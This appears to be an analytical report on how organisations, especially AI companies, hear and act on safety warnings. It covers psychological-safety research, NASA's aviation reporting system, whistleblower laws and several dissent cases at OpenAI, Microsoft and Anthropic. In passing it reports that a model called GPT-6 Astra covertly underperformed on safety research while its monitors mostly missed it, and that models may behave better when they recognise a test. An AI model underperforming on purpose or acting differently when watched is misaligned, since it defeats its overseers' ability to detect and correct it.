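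The interviews are better evidence about why people stay silent than about how often they do. The participants were volunteers from part-time MBA classes at one university, and having stayed silent "at least once" is a low threshold. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan later found, through a laboratory experiment and two surveys, that a feeling of powerlessness plays a key part in silence, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up*. IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?* reports that the effect was much weaker among employees who saw their supervisor as open to input.

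### Psychological safety

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members won't embarrass, reject or punish each other for taking interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or challenging the boss. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) distinguishes it from closeness, because members of a close-knit team may be less willing to disagree with each other.

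Amy Edmondson had reached the idea through an unexpected result. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises her 1996 study of eight units in two teaching hospitals, in which she expected better-led units to have fewer drug errors. For six months, trained investigators read patients' charts, visited the units and collected confidential reports from staff. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient-days, depending on the unit. Units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly had more errors, with a correlation of 0.74.

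Edmondson found that better-led hospital units had more recorded errors, even after she allowed for the severity of patients' illnesses. She thought staff in those units were more willing to report errors. Errors known only from voluntary reports had a 0.79 correlation with coaching, while those that also turned up in charts had a correlation of 0.31, which was not statistically significant. If the better-led units had just made more errors, the errors found in charts should have risen with coaching about as strongly as the others.

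A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey answers, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates for all but one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

With only eight units, however, the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be due to chance. Edmondson also acknowledged that her data could not separate the errors staff made from the errors investigators detected, so the study does not show whether patients were safer in the open units.

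Edmondson's larger 1999 study covered 427 members of 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer. Psychological safety correlated at 0.80 with the teams' own reports of their learning behaviour, which included seeking feedback and discussing errors. This figure is probably too high, because the same people answered both sets of questions in one survey. The correlation with ratings by managers outside the team was 0.60 for learning behaviour and 0.47 for performance. Psychological safety no longer predicted performance once Edmondson accounted for learning behaviour. This is what we'd expect if safety improves performance by changing what team members do, although a survey taken at one time can't show which caused which.

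Members of the same team tended to give similar answers about psychological safety, and their answers tended to differ from those of other teams. About 39% of the variation in individual answers lay between teams in the same company. This is another reason to look at testers' answers separately from an AI company's average.

Edmondson also proposed that people admit errors when they believe that the team won't reject them and that it can make good use of the information. The second belief corresponds to h. Evidence for its effect was mixed, because confidence in the team's abilities helped predict outside managers' ratings of the team's learning, but not members' own ratings. Still, a quarter of the employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed had kept quiet because speaking up seemed pointless.

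Later research broadly supports the link between psychological safety and openness. In 2017 Lance Frazier and colleagues combined 136 samples in a meta-analysis. Most of the relationships they expected were statistically significant, but many were only moderate in strength, according to State of Michigan's *Questions about Psychological Safety Answered*. Infection Control Today's *Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk Safety Talk* describes a study that surveyed 54 nursing teams in four Belgian hospitals and looked at their error reports six months later. Nurses who felt safe admitting mistakes to their supervisors were more likely to report them, according to *Nurses speak up when they feel safe, study says* (2013). These results concern the reporting step of the four-step chain. They are much weaker evidence that psychologically safe teams have fewer serious failures, which also depends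 on what happens to the reports.

### How US aviation gets people to report mistakes

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport narrowly missed a mountain after misunderstanding an instruction. United shared a warning only within the company. In December, TWA Flight 514 hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme the following May. But pilots who reported mistakes were confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In April 1976 NASA, which cannot suspend licences, took over receiving the reports. According to NASA (2017), the FAA funds this Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA pays for the director so that the system stays independent.

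NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the system works:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA a report, with the sender's name and address on a strip at the top.
2. Two analysts screen it within five working days. They refer reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached, under the procedure in FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*.
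3. If the report describes a hazard, analysts can send an alert, without identifying details, to an organisation with the authority to fix it.
4. An analyst may phone the sender to clarify details. NASA then returns the strip as proof of filing, removes the identifying data from its records and eventually destroys the original report.
5. Selected reports go into a public database, and NASA publishes extracts in a monthly newsletter.

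The strip matters because it comes with immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record that the person broke a rule, but it won't fine them or suspend their licence as long as four conditions hold. The violation must have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime, an accident or any sign that the person was unfit for the job. The FAA must not have found the person in violation in the previous five years, and the person must have sent the report within 10 days of the violation or of becoming aware of it. A separate regulation, which NASA (2016) quotes, bars the FAA from using the report itself for enforcement, except in cases of accidents and crimes.

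This design lowers C and can even make it negative. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude and fears the FAA noticed has a selfish reason to file. But the immunity covers only honest mistakes, and NASA states that the system is not for whistleblowing. A similar scheme for AI could help an engineer who accidentally switched off a monitor, but it would do little for one who wanted to report that an executive had knowingly released a deceptive model.

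Reports to NASA grew from about 400 a month in the early days to 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports. NASA has no authority to fix problems itself. Earlier evaluations found that about 40% of recipients took action after an alert bulletin. In one 2023 case, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that was hard to see in bad weather.

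Nobody has shown how many crashes the reporting system has prevented. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and collision warnings have also improved, and no comparable country went without these changes. A good reporting system also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the reports. According to the National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed*, the FAA and the US Army had failed to adequately identify and address long-standing weaknesses in how they managed hazards near Washington's Reagan airport before the midair collision there in January 2025. The FAA is still trying to get more information, and in October 2026 it issued an order protecting certain safety information that industry groups share voluntarily (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*).

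NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* argues that a single company can use the same principles, and some airlines already do. Anonymity would be harder to provide at an AI company. Removing a pilot's name from a report hides the pilot among many thousands of others, but perhaps only three people have seen the results of a particular deception test, so their manager could guess from the report's contents who wrote it. A system shared by several AI companies would have the same problem if it had to send the report back to the company concerned with enough detail to be useful.

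### Companies with more internal reports

The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch tested whether heavy use of a company's internal reporting system is a good or bad sign. NAVEX, which sells such systems, gave them anonymised data on reports of accounting problems, harassment, theft, safety and other matters. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises their first analysis, which covered more than 900 public companies. The table shows what was associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in use of the system.

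| Outcome | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlement costs | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

Reports to outside regulators did not increase. *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* (Welch and Stubben, 2020) later described data on more than two million reports from over 1,000 companies, in which companies with more reports had fewer government fines.

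Stubben and Welch found that companies with more reports faced fewer lawsuits, which is evidence that report counts don't mainly reflect how many problems a company has. They suggest that managers used the reports to deal with problems early, but their data can't rule out that good management leads both to more reports and to fewer lawsuits. Companies with weak internal controls or rapid growth used their reporting systems less, according to Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines*.

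The effect on lawsuits is also small. If an average company had 100 lawsuits pending the next year, a company with use one standard deviation higher would have about 96. Lawsuits are an imperfect measure of harm, because people don't sue if they don't know a company has harmed them.

Welch and Stubben also found that second-hand reports were more useful on average than first-hand ones for avoiding lawsuits and fines, because people tended to report minor grievances of their own first-hand and serious misconduct by others second-hand. Reports with few details were also particularly useful. Compliance officers explained that some employees wait to see who responds before saying what they know. An AI company that accepted only reports with logs attached would lose these reports, along with vague but correct warnings like those about GPT-4o's tone.

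### Reading a count of reports

These findings don't mean that a high number of reports is always good. The number of reports is the number of problems multiplied by the share that staff report, and an outsider usually knows neither. A unit with 20 problems and a 90% reporting rate would produce 18 reports, while a unit with 40 problems and a 30% rate would produce only 12.

| | Open unit | Quiet unit |
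|---|---|---|
| Problems | 20 | 40 |
| Share that staff report | 90% | 30% |
| Reports | 18 | 12 |
| Problems nobody reports | 2 | 28 |

The quiet unit files a third fewer reports than the other unit but has twice as many problems and 14 times as many unreported ones. Some hospital research has treated fewer reported drug errors as a sign of safer care, a measure that would wrongly rate the quiet unit as safer. Real reporting rates can be far below 30%. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, independent review found about 1,000 medication errors for each one that staff reported, according to *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors*.

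An independent search for problems lets a company estimate both how many problems a unit has and what share of them its staff report. Suppose auditors examine a random sample of each unit's work and find 10 problems in each. In the open unit, staff had already reported 9 of the 10, which suggests a reporting rate of 90%. Staff there reported 18 problems in all, so the estimated total is 18 / 0.9 = 20. In the quiet unit, staff had reported 3 of the 10, which suggests a rate of 30%. They reported 12 problems in all, so the estimated total is 12 / 0.3 = 40. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

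The method assumes that staff are no more likely to have reported the problems auditors find than the ones auditors miss. If staff and auditors both notice only the obvious failures, the audit will overestimate the reporting rate and underestimate the total. A behaviour like GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance could go unnoticed by both. Ten problems is also a small sample. In the quiet unit, staff would usually have already reported between 1 and 6 of the ten, giving estimates of the total from 120 down to 20.

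A company can also plant faults, for example by slipping transcripts of known deceptive behaviour into a tester's normal work. It then knows the true number of faults, at least of that kind. If a tester doesn't report a planted fault, the company still has to find out whether they missed it or kept quiet.

The mix of reports also gives outsiders some evidence of how open a unit is. An open unit should file many reports of near misses and small faults that staff could easily have hidden. If nearly every report concerns a failure that customers had already noticed, staff may be reporting only what they can't hide.

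Changes in report counts over time also need careful interpretation. The aviation system received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%. The pandemic had grounded much of the fleet, so the fall is weak evidence that flying became safer or that pilots became less willing to report. An AI company could sensibly compare the number of reports relative to the amount of testing or internal use. Changes in reporting rules also affect the counts. *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2012) reports that US air traffic controllers filed far more reports after they got a new voluntary programme. A greater willingness to report is a more likely explanation than a sudden decline in the quality of their work.

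Managers can also manipulate the number of reports once it becomes a target. Compliance officers told Stubben and Welch that many executive teams wanted zero reports. NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies* points out that a company can reach that goal by not telling employees about its hotline. If outsiders rewarded high counts instead, managers could ask staff to file trivial reports. The share of auditors' findings that staff had already reported is harder to inflate this way, because managers don't know in advance what the auditors will find.

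## Dissent channels and whistleblower cases at AI companies

A dissent channel is a defined route for staff to raise safety concerns outside their own line of management. It mainly helps with escalation, the third step of the four-step chain, because a safety report achieves little if it stops with a manager who wants to launch on time. If the channel fails, some staff go to regulators or journalists, and others resign and publicly explain why.

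### The companies' own channels

Six large developers offer different routes.

| Company | Where staff can take a concern | Anonymous route |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A manager, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line, a 24-hour reporting service | Yes |
| Anthropic | An emergency alert system, a forum for safety suggestions, or a channel for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes, for breaches of that policy |
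| Google DeepMind | A manager, human resources or Google's compliance helpline | Yes |
| Microsoft | A manager, human resources, the legal team or an online integrity portal | Yes |
| Meta | A manager, human resources, the legal team or a company reporting line | Yes |
| xAI | Government agencies, for imminent threats to public safety | California law requires one |

OpenAI introduced its Integrity Line in April 2024. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) told staff to use whichever route they found most comfortable. The company's current policy has a procedure for AI safety concerns that is separate from the one for misconduct. This is an improvement, because a tester who thinks a model lies to users isn't accusing a colleague of anything, and the people who investigate harassment may not know how to read the results of a deception test.

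Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes the company's three reporting channels. Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), but published one the next month. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI industry whistleblowers, called the policy partial in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) because it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's frontier safety framework. The framework's 2025 text let staff report breaches anonymously to the executive responsible for the framework, and promised a route to board members for complaints about that executive. A model that flatters users might not breach the framework, in which case a tester worried about it would have to use one of the other two channels.

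Google, Microsoft and Meta rely mainly on general corporate hotlines for reports of breaches of law or company policy. Because they are listed in the US, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also requires a committee of each company's board to accept anonymous complaints from staff about accounting and auditing. The Act therefore gives a Google engineer an anonymous way to report misstated revenue to the board, but not to report a deceptive model. In its 2025 risk framework, xAI promised protection for staff who went to government agencies.

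More than one company told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing staff could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval, according to the Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Outsiders have little to check these claims against. By mid-2025, no major AI company had published how many concerns its staff raised or what came of those concerns, whereas NASA publishes such figures for aviation.

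A policy also gives staff less protection than its wording suggests. Most US technology workers are employed at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. AIWI points out that an internal policy doesn't usually create rights that an employee can enforce in court. It also cites research that found over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. This doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier than external reporting, because if about 90% of whistleblowers start internally, they would make up about 90% of retaliation cases even if both routes were equally risky.

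### What the law protects

Drew reports in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI revised its whistleblower policy after Anthropic had taken similar steps, and that California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act now mandate some protections. The table compares both laws with the main federal proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Charles Grassley introduced in May 2025.

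| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, with the EU's whistleblower directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first |
| Who has protection | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Staff, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Employees and contractors |
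| Which concerns | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| Who may receive the report | Managers, colleagues with power to investigate, California's attorney general, federal authorities | The company or a public authority, and the public in limited circumstances | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
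| Reply to the employee | Monthly updates on reports made through the company's anonymous channel | Acknowledgement in seven days, and feedback within three months after that | None specified for companies |

SB 53 comes closest to requiring a complete internal channel. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates, must give covered employees an anonymous way to report. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any director accused in a report. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

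Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A tester who objected to the flattery in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o would probably have had no protection under the law, even if it had been in force. The tester might not have counted as a covered employee, and ChatGPT's tone would have been hard to present as a catastrophic risk. SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or to an outside evaluator such as METR.

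The European rules protect more people but cover only reports about breaches of the law. A researcher who sees a model deceive its testers would need to link the deception to a legal duty, such as the requirement that developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce systemic risks. Most staff at the American companies also work outside the EU, as do those at Google DeepMind's London headquarters.

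Grassley's bill would fill part of this gap across the United States, because it would let employees report serious dangers that broke no law. Congress may instead write broader legislation. In September 2026 Senator Ted Cruz said he was working with two colleagues on a bill about catastrophic risks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026).

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

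OpenAI's contracts once made it very expensive for former staff to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. The company asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise it, and made clear that if he refused, he would lose his vested equity within 60 days. He had already earned this equity as pay, and it was worth about $1.7 million according to the New York Times. He refused in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*.

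After the news site Vox published some of the documents in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not cancel vested equity and released most former staff from the clauses. In July, lawyers for anonymous whistleblowers announced a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. According to a press release by Luskin (2024), the complaint alleged that OpenAI's agreements also kept staff from raising concerns with federal authorities. Grassley questioned Altman about the agreements in a letter dated 1 August, preserved by Longterm Wiki (2024).

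The documents confirmed the specific complaint about the contracts. Kokotajlo was also concerned about OpenAI's overall direction, and had raised this internally, telling Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety". By his account, Altman claimed to agree but little changed.

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published a letter known as "A Right to Warn". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had worked at Google DeepMind. All four signers still at OpenAI stayed anonymous. They asked AI companies to:

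- drop agreements that bar criticism about risk;
- create an anonymous process that reaches the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- support open criticism;
- refrain from retaliating against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI responded to the letter by pointing to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). But the signers wanted a way to raise concerns that was independent of the company they were complaining about.

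Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected to the last request. He argued that leaking a frontier lab's secrets could itself be dangerous, and that the letter would let safety staff disclose them on their own judgement. He thought AI companies had long let employees warn publicly about catastrophe as long as they didn't reveal confidential information. The signers had partly anticipated this objection by accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed. SB 53 later created part of that process, but without an independent expert organisation.

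Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the campaign for offering few details. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its search engine Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this but later confirmed that it had tested an early version in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. The allegation was therefore largely right.

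### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. By his account, he wrote an internal memo warning that the company's security was too weak to keep foreign spies from stealing its models and research. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board, and human resources gave him a formal warning for doing so.

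OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. According to thezvi's summary of his account, the main reason OpenAI gave was that he had leaked information by sharing a brainstorming document with outside researchers six months earlier. Aschenbrenner says that he had removed the confidential details first, and that the company objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027–28, a date already public. He also says OpenAI told him that it dismissed him rather than warning him because of the security memo.

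OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that Leopold Aschenbrenner's security concerns had not led to his dismissal. The newspaper reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023, and the company said it had told the board about that breach before he joined.

The breach supports Aschenbrenner's general claim that OpenAI's security had weaknesses, but it doesn't show why the company dismissed him. If his account is right, the board received his warning and OpenAI punished him for sending it. An anonymous route to the board might have protected him, although OpenAI could easily have traced a detailed memo he had already circulated to colleagues.

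### An engineer's warning about Microsoft's image generator

Most of these disputes concern a company's overall direction, but one at Microsoft began with a single product. In December 2023 Shane Jones, an engineering manager, tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his own time. CNBC reported that he found it produced violent and sexualised images in response to innocuous requests. He reported the problem internally, and Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, which had built the underlying model. When he posted an open letter about the problem, Microsoft's lawyers told him to take it down.

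In March 2024 Jones wrote to Microsoft's board and to the US Federal Trade Commission. Within days of CNBC's report, Microsoft began blocking some of the prompts he had identified. The tool was already public, so his warning couldn't have prevented its release, but it was specific enough for journalists to check by entering the same prompts and looking at the images. A complaint about a model's behaviour inside a company's network would be much harder for them to check.

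### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact there. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. On 8 October they published a four-page letter, and OpenAI answered the next day.

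*OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the letter went to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. The comparison below draws on *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026).

| Point in dispute | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
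|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was how he communicated with METR. Wang says it was access to an executive's email. Balesni says they put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. | An investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information |
| Contact with outsiders | Talking to METR was Korbak's job, and Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material with other companies | It found a pattern of misconduct, which it did not link to METR or the Hugging Face attack |
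| Press leak | They did not leak concerns about monitoring GPT-6 Astra to The Information, a technology news site | It gave no specific public account of the violations |
| Effect on colleagues | Staff are now afraid to speak | The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" |

Wang said OpenAI had given her access to the executive's email for recruiting, and that the IT department never completed her request to remove that access. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI described a "thorough investigation."

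Both sides could be partly right. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI would not have enforced against staff who hadn't raised safety concerns. To find out, an investigator would have to compare OpenAI's treatment of the researchers with its treatment of such staff after similar breaches, and only OpenAI has those records.

In both this case and Aschenbrenner's, OpenAI accused safety staff of mishandling information, and the staff said they had removed confidential details before sharing material outside the company. We would expect this pattern if OpenAI used its confidentiality rules to remove critics. But honest enforcement could also produce it, because safety researchers work with outsiders more than most employees do and so have more chances to break the rules.

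The researchers wanted OpenAI to keep its most advanced models monitorable, let outside auditors work inside the company and protect open discussion. Korbak had already warned publicly that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was becoming less useful to monitors. In September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI that the company had acknowledged Astra would be less monitorable, and asked why METR had received data from only a limited period. In November OpenAI reported that its monitors had mostly missed Astra's underperformance on safety research.

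Later evidence has largely supported their worry about monitoring, but it doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed them, since an employee can be right about a model and still break a confidentiality rule. It is also unclear whether they used a formal dissent channel before they were dismissed. Their letter describes disagreement as an ordinary part of working at OpenAI, and people who can argue openly with their managers may see no need for a formal channel.

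The dismissals may discourage reporting even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Colleagues know that two people who worked on a sensitive investigation lost their jobs, but not exactly which actions led to this. Employees who aren't sure what is prohibited will probably avoid anything that might be, and may share less with outside evaluators than the company's policy allows. OpenAI could reduce this effect by telling staff which conduct broke which rule, although privacy and the risk of a lawsuit may limit what it can say about individuals.

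### David Robinson's essay

Two days after the Journal's report, The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson, who had just resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He said he had led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied its major launches. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his main argument, that OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable. KLVI AM 560's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that he wanted standards as strict as those for nuclear power plants.

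OpenAI answered that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it had paused training its most advanced models until it had more safeguards. Less than a week earlier, it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

Robinson criticised the company's whole method, using the Hugging Face attack as an example. Astra's covert underperformance, which OpenAI disclosed a month later, fits his description of a company that finds some failures only after release. Even more testing before release might have missed it, so the disagreement is partly about how much harm a failure can do before the company notices and fixes it. Trial and error is a poor way to find out whether agents will break into other companies' computers, though it is a reasonable way to improve a chatbot's tone.

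His testimony is more valuable than that of a typical employee who resigns, because someone who writes launch safety reports sees both what testers found and what the company chose to publish. Outsiders would learn more about the four-step chain from a detailed account of one launch, including any finding that managers played down, than from his overall judgment of the culture.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

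Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He argued that researchers see the hazards but continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

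Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners, as Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*. He did not allege that the company had hidden a failure or ignored a report. The interview doesn't mention any attempt to use Anthropic's internal channels, which would have been of limited use because he objected to a race that no single company controls.

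He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested. Giving up that money is good evidence that he was sincere, though he still held OpenAI equity. It is weaker evidence that he was right, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

Some of Anthropic's most senior people largely agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. Hubinger still held his role in late November, which suggests that senior staff, at least, can criticise Anthropic's general course without losing their jobs. It doesn't show what would happen to a junior tester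 who published an embarrassing test result.

US lawmakers responded to Coxon's warning within days, and he was due to testify at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). His central prediction is about the coming years, so evidence has not yet confirmed or refuted it.

### Staff who spoke to Axios

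In November 2026, Axios reported that researchers and executives at OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about how fast to develop AI and whether people could keep control of it (summarised in The New Voice of Ukraine, *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*, 2026). The article drew on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with the companies' internal discussions. Some interviewees thought the technology was already near a critical threshold and that the companies should pause training new models. Others thought people could stay in control even if AI's abilities grew sharply.

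The people interviewed were mostly concerned about unreleased models, which users and most outside evaluators never see. One partly specific concern was that models may behave better when they recognise a test, a problem that Apollo had already raised about GPT-6 Astra. But the summary doesn't identify any model that a company was about to release despite a known failure, or say whether these people had used a formal channel. Amodei said that Anthropic would not speed up training or deployment until it was confident enough in safety and human control.

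Twenty interviews can show that a disagreement exists but not how common it is, because journalists don't choose staff at random and worried staff have more reason to talk to them. The interviews do include people who still work at the company, whom the other cases mostly leave out.

### Why public dissent is weak evidence

The table compares the cases on the questions that matter most for predicting whether a company will catch an alignment failure.

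| Case | Main concern | Internal route tried? | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Specific contracts | Kokotajlo objected to OpenAI directly | Documents confirmed it |
| "Right to Warn", 2024 | General course and weak protection | Yes, by Kokotajlo | Microsoft confirmed the one specific testing allegation |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Security | Yes, as far as the board | Partial support on security; reason for dismissal disputed |
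| Jones at Microsoft, 2023–24 | Specific image generator | Yes | Microsoft blocked some prompts |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026 | Monitoring and outside audits | Through their ordinary work | Support on monitoring; reason for dismissal disputed |
| Robinson, 2026 | General course | Unclear | Partial support |
| Coxon, 2026 | General course | Unclear | Too early to say |
| Axios interviews, 2026 | General course and unreleased models | Unclear | Support on models recognising tests |

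None of these people publicly described an unreleased model with a known alignment failure that managers had decided to launch anyway. Achiam's account of the unwritten rules helps explain why. Employees can say that AI might kill everyone because this opinion reveals no secrets, but they would have to disclose confidential information to say that a particular model failed a deception test. The public record therefore contains many general warnings but few of the specific ones that would test the four-step chain. The lack of public reports of such a failure is almost no evidence that none occurred.

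Contracts can also keep former employees' criticism out of the public record. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said that people who had signed them could still raise safety concerns. A comparison of AI companies a year earlier based on how many former employees criticised them would therefore have reflected differences in contracts as much as differences in safety.

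The number of people willing to sign a letter also depends on how much they risk by signing. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that in July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter saying that industry and governments may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks. That is 94 times as many as signed "A Right to Warn". Concern had probably grown, but OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the 2026 letter, so their staff had little to fear from signing it.

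Large companies will also have more public resignations than small ones. Suppose 1 in 1,000 employees resigns publicly over safety each year, however well the company handles concerns. A company with 500 staff would have a 39% chance of at least one such resignation (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰), and one with 5,000 staff would have a 99% chance. Resignations may come in clusters, because seeing one colleague speak out can encourage others.

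A public safety resignation could be a slightly good sign about a company. Suppose a careless company has a 60% chance of one in a given year and a careful company of the same size has a 40% chance. If we start with a 50% probability that a company is careless, a resignation would raise it to 60%. But if fear of retaliation cuts the careless company's chance of a resignation to 30%, a resignation would instead lower the probability that the company is careless to 43%, and a year without one would raise it to 54%. An outsider who doesn't know how much the staff fear retaliation can't tell which case applies.

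Public silence is hard to interpret, because employees who say nothing may be satisfied, intimidated, or waiting for an answer to a concern they have raised internally. About three quarters of SEC whistleblower award recipients had first tried to address the problem inside their organisation. If AI staff behave similarly, most warnings start inside the company, out of public view, and a public resignation usually comes late in the process.

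Some public accounts are still much more useful than others. Jones named a product, gave prompts that others could try, and said when he had first reported the problem. Such details let outsiders check whether the failure was real and how long the company took to act, whatever they think of the person who reported it.

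## How organisations respond to early warnings

Microsoft took about three months to block some of the prompts that Shane Jones had warned it about. A warning can reach people with the power to act on it and still change nothing for months, often without anyone deciding to ignore it. Someone looks into the problem and judges it minor, perhaps because the same thing happened before and did no harm. Colleagues who are less sure assume that stopping the work is somebody else's decision. The work continues, and if nothing goes wrong, the next warning looks less serious.

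### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past two rubber seals called O-rings. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had known for years that gas was damaging these seals.

The design of the space shuttle's booster joints allowed for no damage to their seals. When engineers found erosion on a seal after the second flight, in 1981, they studied it, decided that the joint still had enough safety margin, and kept flying. Later flights came back with more damage, and engineers gradually widened the range they considered acceptable. By the summer of 1985 NASA was worried enough to put a formal constraint on launches, but the manager of the booster project waived it for each flight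 that followed.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People notice a departure from what they expected, find a reason to accept it, and then judge the next departure against that one. Vaughan found that staff had mostly followed NASA's procedures, including a formal review before each flight, and she rejected the popular view that managers had knowingly broken rules to keep to a schedule. An outsider who checked only whether NASA was following its own rules could therefore have missed the problem.

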